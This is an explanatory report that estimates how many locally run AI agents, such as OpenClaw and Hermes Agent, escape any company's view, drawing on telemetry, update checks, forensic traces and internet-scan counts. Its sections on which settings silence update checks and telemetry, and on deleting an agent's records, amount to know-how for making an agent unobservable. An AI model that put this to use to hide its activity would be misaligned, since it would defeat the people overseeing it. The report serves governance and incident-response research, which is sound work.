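# Counting and judging AI agents that run locally and report to no one

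## Local AI agents that no company can see

A local AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, with both the software and the model running on a computer the user controls. The model chooses actions in a loop, and tools carry them out, for instance by opening a file or sending a message. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to produce text in response to other text. If a model is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Most people use models through a provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and can log its use. A local agent doesn't need a provider, so no AI company has a list of these agents, and anyone who wants to count them has to rely on indirect evidence.

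### One home computer

A local AI agent might run on a Linux desktop computer with a good graphics card in someone's spare room. The owner could download Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Ollama, a free program that runs such models, then install OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. OpenClaw, like Hermes Agent, is an agent framework, the program around the model that supplies tools, memory, schedules and message channels. According to TechRadar's August 2026 guide *How to self-host your own AI agent*, OpenClaw can run shell commands, browse the web, read and write files, and connect to messaging apps.

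OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files that both the owner and the agent can edit. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an early account of the software, one file holds information about the user, another holds rules for the agent's behaviour, and a third, HEARTBEAT.md, holds instructions on when and how to connect to other applications. The owner could write there that every half hour the agent should check a folder of invoices, look up any unfamiliar payee online, and send a Telegram message if a bill is overdue.

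The framework starts every half hour. It assembles a prompt from the memory files, the list of tools and the standing instruction, and passes it to Qwen3.8 on the same machine. The model outputs a request to list the folder. The framework lists it, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The next requests may be to open one invoice, then fetch a web page, then send a message. When the output contains no further request, the framework stops until the next half hour. This is a persistent agent, one that runs continuously or on a schedule without a person starting each task.

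Local inference means running a model on hardware its user controls, so that prompts and answers pass through no AI company. Other services still handle some of the agent's activity, such as a visit to a payee's website or a message sent over Telegram, but their records do not necessarily show that an agent was responsible.

### Self-hosted does not mean hidden

If OpenClaw is set to send its prompts to Anthropic or OpenAI instead of to Qwen3.8, the computer, schedule, files and tools stay the same. But the provider now receives every prompt, including whatever the agent has read from the invoices, and produces every answer. It can log all of this, tie it to a paying account and close that account. Both setups are "self-hosted" in the usual sense, but only the one with Qwen3.8 hides the agent from providers.

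The second arrangement seems to be the usual one. The TechRadar guide lists a key to a provider's service among its requirements and includes a local model only as an option for readers with a suitable graphics card. The guide's minimum machine has 4 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.8 27B needs more than three times that for its parameters alone, even when heavily compressed, so a machine near the minimum can only use a model of that size remotely. *Agents Unleashed* lists two default models, one of them Anthropic's Claude Opus, which only providers run. It also describes Mac Minis selling out as hobbyists bought separate machines to keep their agents running day and night. Those sales are weak evidence of local inference, because the buyers wanted an always-on machine kept separate from their private data, and a Mac Mini serves that purpose equally well when the model runs in a data centre.

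An agent that uses an open-weight model can still be visible to a company. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has downloadable parameters, but Moonshot also sells access to it on its own servers, where customers are as visible as those of any other provider. By contrast, when the Chinese team Nanbeige released a 33-billion-parameter model in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed no confirmed public service offering it, so its first outside users presumably had to run it themselves.

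Even an agent that uses local inference may give itself away. It may send telemetry, which is data about its own use that software sends to its maker. It may make an update check, a request asking whether a newer version exists, and so reveal that the installation is alive. Or it may be exposed, meaning reachable from the public internet, in which case a scan can count it. The hidden population consists of the persistent agents that use local inference, are not exposed, and send no telemetry or update checks. In symbols,

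H = N × p × l × u × s

where N is the number of installations of a framework, p the share that are persistent, l the share of those that use local inference, u the share of those that are not exposed, and s the share of what remains that send nothing to the maker. With purely illustrative values, a million installations might give 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9,000 hidden agents. Raise l to 0.3 and s to 0.5, which is no less plausible on its face, and the answer is 67,500. The "millions of installations" that *Agents Unleashed* reports from OpenClaw's first days therefore say very little about H.

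Each share in the formula applies to the group left after the previous steps. The TechRadar guide recommends self-hosting to people who do not want their files and prompts on other companies' servers. People who run models locally for that reason are probably more likely than the average user to turn off telemetry too. If so, multiplying averages for all users would give too small a number.

### What downloadable models can do in late 2026

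The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Other measures give similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October.

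These figures describe models that almost nobody can run at home. A model's parameters take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

and the computer needs some further memory for the text it is working on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, gives a size of 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each that is 5,600 gigabytes, and rounding every parameter to 4 bits, a common form of compression, still leaves 1,400. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the same two figures and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro can run out of any provider's sight, but only for someone with a large server.

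Home hardware can run models about a hundredth of that size. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) tried four of them, including Qwen3.8 27B, on one MacBook Pro in his dining room, as he describes in *Going Deeply into the Weeds & Standing Up a New Local LLM*. In August, Dent (2026) reported on another, Meta's Muse Glimmer, in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. Two more arrived in the autumn. Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough for a MacBook, is covered in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). MiniCPM5-15B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, is smaller, and Artificial Analysis covered it in December 2026.

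All of these can be compared on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table gives scores on the index's fifth version. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra's score plus the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The memory column is calculated with the formula above.

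| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Index score | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion | 7.5 GB | 11 | home computer |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 6 | home computer |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 13 GB | 20 | home computer |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 20 | home computer |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 16.5 GB | 20 | home computer |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 46 | large server |
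| GPT-6.2 Astra | undisclosed | undisclosed | 62 | provider only |

The best models that fit on a home computer score less than half as high as the best open-weight model and about a third as high as the leading closed models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The 2026 index scores do not convert into months, so they cannot be used to check whether that estimate still holds.

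An overall score is also a poor guide to what a model can do as an agent. Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B have the same index score, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis measured 30% for Nanbeige4.3-33B and 6% for Qwen3.8 27B. The 30% is well below the 67% that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached. It is more than double the firm's result for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 13%, which Franzen (2026) relays in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. On this one test, a laptop model from November beat a very large model from July 2026 that needed a server. The gap between Nanbeige4.3-33B and Kimi K3.1 Pro is smaller on routine chores in business software, where they scored 53% and 73%. Sorting invoices is much closer to those chores than to research physics.

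Speed also limits what local agents can do. Inkling 2 Mini produced about 152,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each task in the index. At an assumed 30 tokens a second, a home machine would take about 84 minutes per task and finish around 17 a day. Running a model at home also does not produce better results than using a cheap provider. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28 on the index at 15 cents a task. People who run demanding jobs locally mostly do so for other reasons, such as privacy, freedom from a provider's rules, or the pleasure of tinkering.

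### Why the number matters

If an agent began to send fraudulent messages or probe other people's computers, a provider might notice the pattern in its logs. With a hidden agent, only the owner and the people targeted are left to notice. The number of hidden agents sets an upper bound on how much of this activity could go on without any company being able to see it. The bound is loose, since most of these agents presumably do routine work, and the risk from a given number of agents depends on their models. Ten thousand agents with the abilities of Qwen3.8 27B are less worrying than ten thousand with those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the owner of a home machine can switch to a better model in an afternoon, which makes the agent more capable without changing the count.

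The number of hidden agents also matters for incident response, the work of containing a security failure after it is discovered. OpenClaw users can install extensions, called skills, and *Agents Unleashed* reports that skills written to steal data have proliferated. If investigators identify one, the public directory of skills can delist it, but copies already installed will remain. Providers can search their logs for traces of the skill and warn the affected customers. Suppose these warnings lead 10,000 owners to remove it. If 500 hidden agents also had the skill, the incident is nearly over, but if 90,000 did, the response has dealt with only a tenth of the problem. The investigators couldn't determine from the providers' logs which was the case.

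Some rules for AI assume that a company runs the model and can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, suspend accounts and report serious incidents. Proposals to give agents identifiers and activity logs are also easiest to carry out through a provider. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. A provider might have caught a customer doing this, but nobody is in a position to catch someone doing it on their own server. GLM-5.3 scored 32 on the index, well above any model in the table that fits on home hardware, so for now this concerns people with serious hardware more than hobbyists. Whether the gap in the rules is tolerable depends largely on what share of agents are hidden. Rules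 for providers would reach nearly all agents if the hidden share were a fraction of a percent, but if it were a fifth, those rules would miss many of the people who did not want to be watched.

Evidence about AI agents that run locally and report to no one has to be indirect, and it can at best put bounds on their number. Astronomers can estimate the amount of dark matter from its pull on visible stars and galaxies because all mass exerts gravity in a known proportion. No similar law connects the number of hidden agents to anything an outsider can observe. An agent may have no measurable effect outside the home where it runs. If it sorts files on a home computer, for example, it adds a little to the electricity bill, but the same increase could come from a video game.

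The first question is how many hidden agents there are, or at least the lowest and highest totals consistent with the evidence and stated assumptions. The second is whether they are also less supervised than agents that a company can see. Supervision here means a person's actual ability and habit of noticing what an agent does and stopping it in time. An agent that no outsider can observe may still be closely supervised, because its owner may read every message it sends. A provider's log counts as supervision only if someone reads it and acts on it, and a customer of a large provider may have set up an agent and forgotten about it.

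## Who can still see a local agent

A local agent keeps its owner's prompts away from AI companies, but installing and using it still leaves traces with several other parties.

### From installation to daily use

OpenClaw comes as a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. When the owner installs it, the registry receives the computer's internet address and the package's name and version, but not whether the owner ever runs the program. No single registry has a full list of installations, because other software is distributed in other ways. Nous Research's documentation index, *Hermes Agent*, gives an installation script on GitHub for the framework of that name. llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models much as Ollama does, is available from four package managers, as a Docker image, as ready-made files and as source code.

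The owner then downloads Qwen3.8 27B from Ollama's model library. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists "model download metadata" among the data the company may collect. Of all the outside traces, this one comes closest to showing local inference, since people have little reason to download 13.5 gigabytes of parameters except to run them. But people who only chat with the model, or try it once, leave the same record. Copying the file to five more computers on a memory stick leaves no further record.

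The invoice check runs every half hour. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, according to its *FAQ*, so OpenClaw's prompt reaches the model without crossing any network. The agent becomes visible when it uses a tool. If it fetches a payee's website, the site's server can log the home's internet address, the page and the time. If it runs a search first, a search company gets the query, which probably contains the payee's name.

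Owners may not know which search company receives their agent's queries. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration*, Hermes Agent rotates queries among the free tiers of four firms, Exa, Parallel, Firecrawl and Keenable, if the owner has chosen no search service and supplied no access keys. The owner can instead run SearXNG, a free search program, at home, but SearXNG still sends queries to outside search engines. If a search through the chosen service fails, Hermes by default retries it with the four firms, though a separate setting turns this off.

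When a bill is overdue, OpenClaw sends a message through a Telegram bot, an automated account that the owner has registered. Telegram can see the bot, the recipient and the text, because conversations with bots are not end-to-end encrypted. It can't see what produced the text, and a ten-line script that reports the weather uses the same kind of account. The software agency RapidDev's *Is Hermes Agent HIPAA compliant?* (2026) describes Hermes Agent's default WhatsApp connection as an unofficial bridge that emulates a WhatsApp Web session, so to WhatsApp the agent resembles one more browser on its owner's account.

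The household's internet service provider carries all of these connections. It can see where they go, when, and how much data they involve, but usually not what they contain. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) summarises an earlier study of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, in which captured traffic showed connections to OpenAI but the messages were encrypted. A local agent's traffic is harder to recognise because it includes no connections to a company like OpenAI. It consists of a daily request to OpenClaw, short exchanges with Telegram and visits to a few websites, all mixed with the household's other browsing, so picking it out is prone to error.

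Security software can observe more because it runs on the computer itself, where it can monitor programs, files and commands before anything is encrypted. On an office laptop it usually reports to the employer, but a Linux desktop at home may have no security software.

| Observer | What it sees | What removes the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | internet address, package, version, time | copying the software from another computer |
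| Model library | internet address, model, time of download | copying the model file from another computer |
| Framework maker | for OpenClaw, a daily request with version, system and approximate location | turning off update checks |
| Messaging service | account, contacts, times, often the text | using the agent only at its own keyboard, or running a private chat server |
| Websites, search firms and other tools | internet address, queries, pages requested | disabling web tools |
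| Internet service provider | destinations, times, amounts of data | disconnecting; a VPN only moves this view to the VPN company |
| Security software | programs, files, commands, connections | removing it, or using a computer that has none |
| Owner's disk | settings, memory, conversations, tool calls | deleting the files and any backups |

To recognise a hidden agent, an observer would need to know that a persistent agent is running and that its model runs on the same machine. The npm registry and OpenClaw's makers have data only on the framework, and the model library has data only on the model. Matching their records by internet address would be unreliable, because a household's devices share one address, which often changes. Only security software and the owner's disk regularly contain both pieces of information.

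### What four programs send

According to OpenClaw's documentation, its makers collect data through an update check that each installation makes once a day by default. The request includes the OpenClaw version, the operating system, the version of Node.js (the program that runs OpenClaw's code), the type of processor, and whether the request came from the command line or the gateway. It doesn't identify the user, the machine or the installation. A running gateway repeats the check 24 hours after a successful one.

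The receiving server adds a country, region, city and time zone, which come from Cloudflare, the network company that handles the connection. OpenClaw keeps these with the rest of the record for three months but does not store the internet address. A record might read "version 2026.8.2, Mac, ARM processor, gateway, Leeds". Two identical Macs in Leeds would produce identical records, and nobody could tell these from the records of one Mac that had asked twice.

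The word "gateway" in such a record means the request came from the part of OpenClaw that stays running and passes messages to the agent, so a daily request is some evidence of a persistent agent. The record contains nothing about the model, so OpenClaw's makers can receive a request from the spare room every day without learning that the agent uses local inference.

The optional feature statistics also include the messaging channels and families of model services that the owner has configured, some of the plugins, and the number of sessions begun in the past day. They omit model names and do not show whether the agent used a listed service. They are off by default. The interactive setup offers them with "No thanks" already selected, and scripted installations never opt in automatically. If the owner turns them on, they are sent with the daily update check.

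Some of the settings that sound as if they stop everything do not.

| Setting | Daily update check | Feature statistics |
|---|---|---|
| none changed | sent | not sent |
| `openclaw telemetry on` | sent | sent |
| `openclaw telemetry off` | sent | not sent |
| `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` | sent | not sent |
| `update.checkOnStart: false` | not sent | not sent |
| `OPENCLAW_NO_AUTO_UPDATE=1` | not sent | not sent |

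An owner who sets `DO_NOT_TRACK` for privacy may believe the installation is silent, while the server still records its city every day. For counting, this means that an owner's wish for privacy hides an agent only if the owner also finds the right setting. Conversely, a home installation can be silent without its owner choosing it, if it happens to have the environment variable `CI` set. This variable marks automated software tests, and OpenClaw normally sends nothing when it is on because such tests would vastly outnumber real users.

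The server's code also supports reports on whether updates succeeded and an aggregate installation count. The update settings control the update reports, so `DO_NOT_TRACK` would not stop those either.

ClawHub, the public directory of OpenClaw skills, separately records which of its skills some users have on their computers. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* explains that ClawHub receives this list when a logged-in user runs `clawhub sync`. It stores the list under the user's account, along with a shortened folder name. If a skill were found to be malicious, ClawHub could therefore identify some affected owners whom no AI provider could find. It would miss everyone who stayed logged out, never ran the command, or set `CLAWHUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1`.

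Ollama states in its policy that it does not collect or have access to prompts and answers that people process locally. It may collect the app version, request counts, the internet address, the device name, the operating system and a general location. Request counts could help reveal an agent, since a computer that queries its model every half hour through the night looks more like an agent than like a person chatting. But the policy covers Ollama's website, software and cloud service together, so it doesn't show which of these data a particular Linux desktop sends. Ollama also offers models on its own servers, and anyone who picks one of those is using a provider.

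Whether Ollama checks for updates depends on the version. According to an older copy of the FAQ, the macOS and Windows apps download updates automatically, while Linux users update by running the installation script again. In the 2024 code, the desktop app checked for updates every hour. When a user asked that year for a way to turn the checks off, the Ollama team pointed to a stand-alone Mac program without the update function. If this is still how Ollama works, a MacBook with the ordinary app contacts Ollama up to 24 times a day, while the spare-room Linux machine makes no automatic update checks.

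Ollama's requests may also be easier to link than OpenClaw's. In version 0.9.0, Ollama's code for signing requests reads a key from the user's home folder and attaches the matching public key to each signature. Anyone who received several signed requests could tell whether they came from the same installation. But the signing code doesn't determine which requests are signed, so this way of counting machines is possible but undemonstrated.

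llama.cpp needs no company at all once the model is on the disk. Debian's manual for its server program lists several ways to load a model: from a file on the computer, from a web address, or from a repository on Docker Hub or Hugging Face, a large public library of models. An owner who gives a repository name contacts that library for at least the first download. A code change titled *server: --offline mode* added a switch for working without the network. As for telemetry, Chan (2026), in *Local AI Privacy Audit*, lists llama.cpp as having none, and no update checks either. Chan's article is a hobbyist's comparison of eight tools and would be weak evidence alone, but anyone can test the claim by watching the program's connections. Even if it is right, an OpenClaw agent that uses llama.cpp still makes OpenClaw's daily check.

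Hermes Agent's update checks go to GitHub, not to Nous Research, the company that makes it. Each installation checks GitHub for changes to the main copy of the code at most once every 24 hours, and tries again after an hour if the check fails. None of the four update settings that Nous Research lists turns these checks off. GitHub may therefore be better able than Nous Research to count Hermes installations.

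According to the documentation, these update checks happen in the command-line banner, the terminal interface, the dashboard and the desktop app, which a person normally opens. If the background service that answers Telegram messages doesn't check for updates itself, an agent that runs unattended for months could send fewer requests than one whose owner uses it every day. A count based on update checks would then miss persistent agents in particular.

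Hermes also downloads a list of models for its selection menu. According to Nous Research's *Model Catalog*, the list comes from the company's documentation site, and Hermes uses a built-in copy when it cannot reach the site. It downloads a new list only when the owner opens the menu and the saved one has expired, which happens after 24 hours in the configuration Nous Research shows. Setting `enabled: false` stops the downloads. Since the site is published through GitHub Pages, these requests too may appear in GitHub's logs rather than Nous Research's.

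Hermes Agent's daily request to GitHub reveals that an installation is active. An unaffiliated website, also called *Hermes Agent*, overlooks this when it promises "Zero telemetry, zero data collection", and RapidDev overlooks it too when it calls the program "silent". The promise does seem close to the truth for usage statistics. According to a comment in the default configuration file, which RapidDev quotes, collection is opt-in, the program writes the figures only to a local folder, and "no remote sink exists".

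RapidDev is more useful on the traces that remain after a switch to a local model. Hermes can use a paid service called the Tool Gateway, which routes searches, image requests, speech, browser sessions and commands through Nous Research to five outside companies. The owner enables it for each tool, separately from choosing a model, so it can stay on after the model runs locally. Outside tool servers can also stay on, as can a bundled tracing plugin. The plugin is off by default, but when enabled it sends records of conversations to another company's cloud unless the owner redirects it. RapidDev charges clients to close these gaps, so it has a reason to emphasize them, but they follow from how the software works.

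### What remains on the owner's disk

Gruber and Hilgert, who research digital forensics, studied what OpenClaw leaves behind on the computer that runs it. They believe theirs is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They used a version from February 2026 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They saved a complete image of the machine's disk, then carried out one action at a time, such as installing, configuring or instructing the agent, and saved another image after each. The difference between the images from before and after an action contains the traces of that action.

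A program compared each pair of images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamp. The researchers filtered out the operating system's routine background changes and opened the files that remained. They knew what they had asked the agent to do, so they could check whether the files recorded it correctly. They had also read the source code to learn where the software was likely to store data.

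Nearly everything was in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The richest files are the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the model's answers, and each tool call with its arguments, result and time. For shell commands, they may also give the duration and exit code. Other files hold the agent's settings and several earlier versions of them, its memory, the files users sent it, its scheduled jobs and a log of each scheduled run.

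Deleting a conversation in OpenClaw removes the session from the index and adds the word "deleted" and a timestamp to the transcript's filename, but leaves the contents in place. The separate runtime logs sit in a temporary folder, and OpenClaw deletes those older than 24 hours when it starts up or when its logging settings change. A tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript, but an investigator who arrives a week later will probably have no log to compare with the transcript.

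The files also record the agent's model and provider, and the transcript notes any change of model during a session. An examiner with access to the disk could therefore tell whether an agent uses local inference, which the update check does not reveal. Identifying persistent agents takes more care. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md instead, so an examiner who checked only the list of scheduled jobs would miss some persistent agents.

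A hidden agent may leave a fuller record on its owner's machine than an agent that uses a provider. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning text it receives, but the providers of leading closed models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries. Many open-weight models produce their reasoning as ordinary text, which stays on the owner's machine. This comparison is an inference from how the software works, because Gruber and Hilgert report results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also caution that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what led to its answer.

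The invoice agent can leave far more evidence on its own machine than on OpenClaw's server. It runs every half hour, or 4,320 times in 90 days, and its transcripts could hold the files it opened and the messages it sent each time. OpenClaw's server would have about 90 records for the same period, with nothing to show that they came from one machine. If update checks were off, the server would have no records, but the local transcripts would be just as complete.

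The owner may not see everything the agent does. An owner who follows it through Telegram gets its messages, but depending on the model, the display may leave out its reasoning and tool calls. The transcript includes them, but the owner has to open the file to see them.

Hermes Agent keeps comparable records in its folder, including a database of sessions and messages, error and message logs, memory files and scheduled jobs. No equivalent study has tested how long these survive. The OpenClaw study covered only one operating system, did not examine working memory or network traffic, and did not follow the files over long periods. OpenClaw also changes quickly, so later versions may store things differently. An owner who wants no record can delete the agent's whole folder.

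### Four cases, from provider-served to offline

The four cases below run from most to least visible.

| Case | Where the model runs | What outsiders can observe | Hidden population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-served | on a company's servers | prompts and answers, usually tied to an account | no |
| Local and countable | on the user's hardware | update checks, telemetry or an exposed address | no |
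| Local and silent | on the user's hardware | ordinary web and messaging traffic | yes, if persistent |
| Offline | on the user's hardware | nothing over the network | yes, if persistent |

Many Hermes Agent users probably use a model served by a provider. Nous Research recommends running the software through its own paid service, Nous Portal, although it also publishes a guide to running everything at home with Ollama. The company handles prompts and outputs sent through the Portal, and its *Privacy Policy* allows it to disclose them to model providers, business partners and others.

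The spare-room agent is local and countable under OpenClaw's default settings. Setting `update.checkOnStart` to false makes it local and silent, provided it is not exposed and the owner doesn't report it in some other way, such as through `clawhub sync`. It can still search the web and send Telegram messages. If the owner made it offline, it could still sort invoices but could no longer look up a payee or send a warning to a phone.

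Some agents fit more than one case. Hermes Agent can switch to a backup provider when its main model fails, so an agent may use local inference in the morning and a provider in the afternoon. For counting, it makes sense to classify an agent by the most visible thing it does during the period. The framework's update checks count, even if they go to another company, as Hermes Agent's do. Ollama's update checks alone do not count, because they show only that someone has installed a program for running models, and most such installations may have no agent attached.

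The later estimates cover persistent agents that are either local and silent or offline, the group labeled H in the formula given earlier. Offline agents are harder to estimate because internet scans and network monitoring can't detect them. Only surveys, hardware records or inspection of the computers themselves could. Offline agents are also the least able to affect anyone outside the home, and are probably the smaller group, because much of what people want from an agent requires a connection.

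## Estimating unexposed machines from exposed ones

Internet scans cannot find hidden agents, but they find thousands of exposed machines running the same software. Estimates of the whole population scaled up from these machines may be unreliable.

### Dividing by the exposure fraction

An internet scan sends connection requests to a very large number of public addresses and records what answers. Suppose it finds E machines running a program, and a share f of all the machines running that program are exposed. Then

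total = E ÷ f

and the number of unexposed machines is E × (1 − f) ÷ f. The share f is the exposure fraction. If it is 10%, each exposed machine stands for ten, nine of which no scan can reach.

One large study of Ollama found about 23,000 machines that stayed reachable over many scans. The table divides that number by several possible values for the fraction of machines that are exposed. These values are illustrative, not measured.

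| Exposure fraction (illustrative) | Total machines | Unexposed machines |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 115,000 | 92,000 |
| 5% | 460,000 | 437,000 |
| 1% | 2,300,000 | 2,277,000 |
| 0.5% | 4,600,000 | 4,577,000 |

Lowering the assumed fraction of exposed machines from 5% to 0.5% adds more than four million machines to the estimate, although the scan result is the same. The estimate is most sensitive when the fraction is small. Raising the fraction from 0.5% to 1% lowers the total by 2.3 million machines, while raising it from 20% to 20.5% lowers it by fewer than 3,000. The real fraction is probably small, because Ollama and OpenClaw accept only local connections by default.

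A more accurate scan would barely improve the estimate. If the exposed count is wrong by 10%, the total is wrong by 10%, but a guess at the fraction of machines that are exposed can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The scan alone can't provide that fraction, because calculating it requires the total. For example, dividing 23,000 exposed machines by an assumed two million installations gives 1.15%, and dividing 23,000 by 1.15% only returns the assumed two million.

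### What the Ollama study counted

The figure of 23,000 comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by Censys, which continuously scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Over 293 days, the study recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries. The 23,000 are the hosts that appeared more than 100 times. They made up about 13% of all hosts and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Another 36%, or about 63,000 hosts, appeared only once.

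The total of 175,108 includes every host that appeared at any time in almost ten months, so the number online at once was much smaller. The scans made 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If they recorded each reachable host roughly once a day, then about 24,700 hosts were online on an average day, a seventh of the total.

Changing addresses inflate the count of unique hosts. Censys records each host under its internet address (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, *Censys*, 2025). Household addresses often change, and a home computer that got a new one every 30 days would be counted as about ten hosts over the study.

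The same address changes can keep a home computer out of the persistent group. With daily scans, an address that lasts 30 days can produce only about 30 observations, well short of 100. The computer could run all year and still count as ten short-lived hosts. Rented servers usually keep their addresses, so the 23,000 persistent hosts probably overrepresent servers relative to home computers. SentinelLABS likewise found that the always-on hosts behave more like cloud services than the full list of hosts would suggest.

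Some exposed hosts are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and record attackers. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoy Ollama servers on cloud and university networks. *Ollama Drama* (2025), an unrelated Censys investigation, found 21,100 Ollama hosts in a one-day snapshot in September 2025. More than half were on a single Amazon network, where over 70% of the hosts offered 49 or more services. At the hosting company Hetzner, no host offered more than 26. Few real users would run so many services on one machine, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which left 10,600. It sent two short questions to the models on those hosts, and only about 1,500 hosts answered at least one, though timeouts may explain some of the missing answers.

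SentinelLABS describes no such filter, and its average of 24,700 observations a day is closer to the unfiltered count of 21,100 than to the filtered count of 10,600. Decoys in data centres usually run around the clock at fixed addresses, so any that the study included would probably be among the 23,000.

Old records can inflate a count even more. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) counted 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025 using FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet scans. That is more than seven times the unfiltered Censys count five months later. When Durumeric and colleagues tested FOFA in 2024, they estimated that only 20% of its records were still accurate and 65% were unique. Together, those rates would leave 13% of the 155,423 services, or about 20,200, which is close to the Censys figure. The adjustment is rough because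 the rates describe all of FOFA's records, not its Ollama records specifically, and Durumeric and colleagues work for a competitor. Still, stale and duplicate records could account for nearly all of the difference.

Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertise support for tool calling. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that the systems connect to other software, but it is weak evidence that a host runs an agent. Tool-calling support means only that a model can write requests for tools, and Ollama would advertise it even if the owner only chatted with the model. The scan does not show whether a framework is connected to the model or whether anything runs on a schedule.

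### Why OpenClaw counts differ so much

An exposed OpenClaw control page is better evidence of an agent, because it belongs to an agent framework. But published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from under 7,000 to over 600,000, and most of the spread seems to come from how people counted.

A scan recognises a program by a fingerprint, which is some feature of its reply, such as the title of its web page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 instances on January 31, 2026 by searching for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control". These titles used the program's two earlier names. It had just been renamed OpenClaw, so the search missed the newest installations. On February 3, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a report from the security firm Hunt.io, found 17,590 instances by searching for all three names. About 9% of those with an identifiable title used the new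 name.

Hunt.io tried other fingerprints, based on the contents of the page and the technical headers sent with it. Most of these searches covered only OpenClaw's two default ports, the numbered channels on which it normally accepts connections, and they returned between 6,801 and 8,260 instances. Many owners had moved the control page to a port that ordinary websites use, and only 47% of the instances were on the main default port. Counts from one company's database therefore differed by a factor of 2.6, depending on the search.

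A fingerprint can also match too many machines. Durumeric and colleagues found that Shodan, another scan search engine, listed 216,000 machines as running CODESYS, a kind of industrial control software, when only about 2,600 of them were. Shodan had applied the label to services on a certain port if their replies contained the words "operating" and "system".

The estimate also depends on whether it counts instances, addresses or owners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. One server can host several copies of OpenClaw, and one copy may answer on more than one port. The number of owners could be smaller still, since one person can rent several servers.

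Counts of exposed OpenClaw instances cover different lengths of time, from a single day to longer periods. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that the security firm Bitsight found more than 30,000 distinct instances in daily scans of the main default port from January 27 to February 8, including those that had since gone offline. Counts also varied greatly by date early in the year, when OpenClaw was spreading quickly. Censys saw the number of exposed instances rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports a still-growing total of more than 40,000 after the first 24 hours of scanning. By February 25, Cato Networks (2026) was citing more than 45,000 from Shodan.

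The figure of half a million has a much weaker basis. In an interview with VentureBeat on March 24, Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live search on Censys and read out "almost half a million". He had seen 230,000 the week before. The article doesn't give the search terms. A week later, the security blog CyberDesserts searched the same database for instances on four ports that Censys had confirmed since the previous day, and found 63,070 (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). Maor's search was probably much broader, though more than 430,000 instances could in principle have disappeared in a week.

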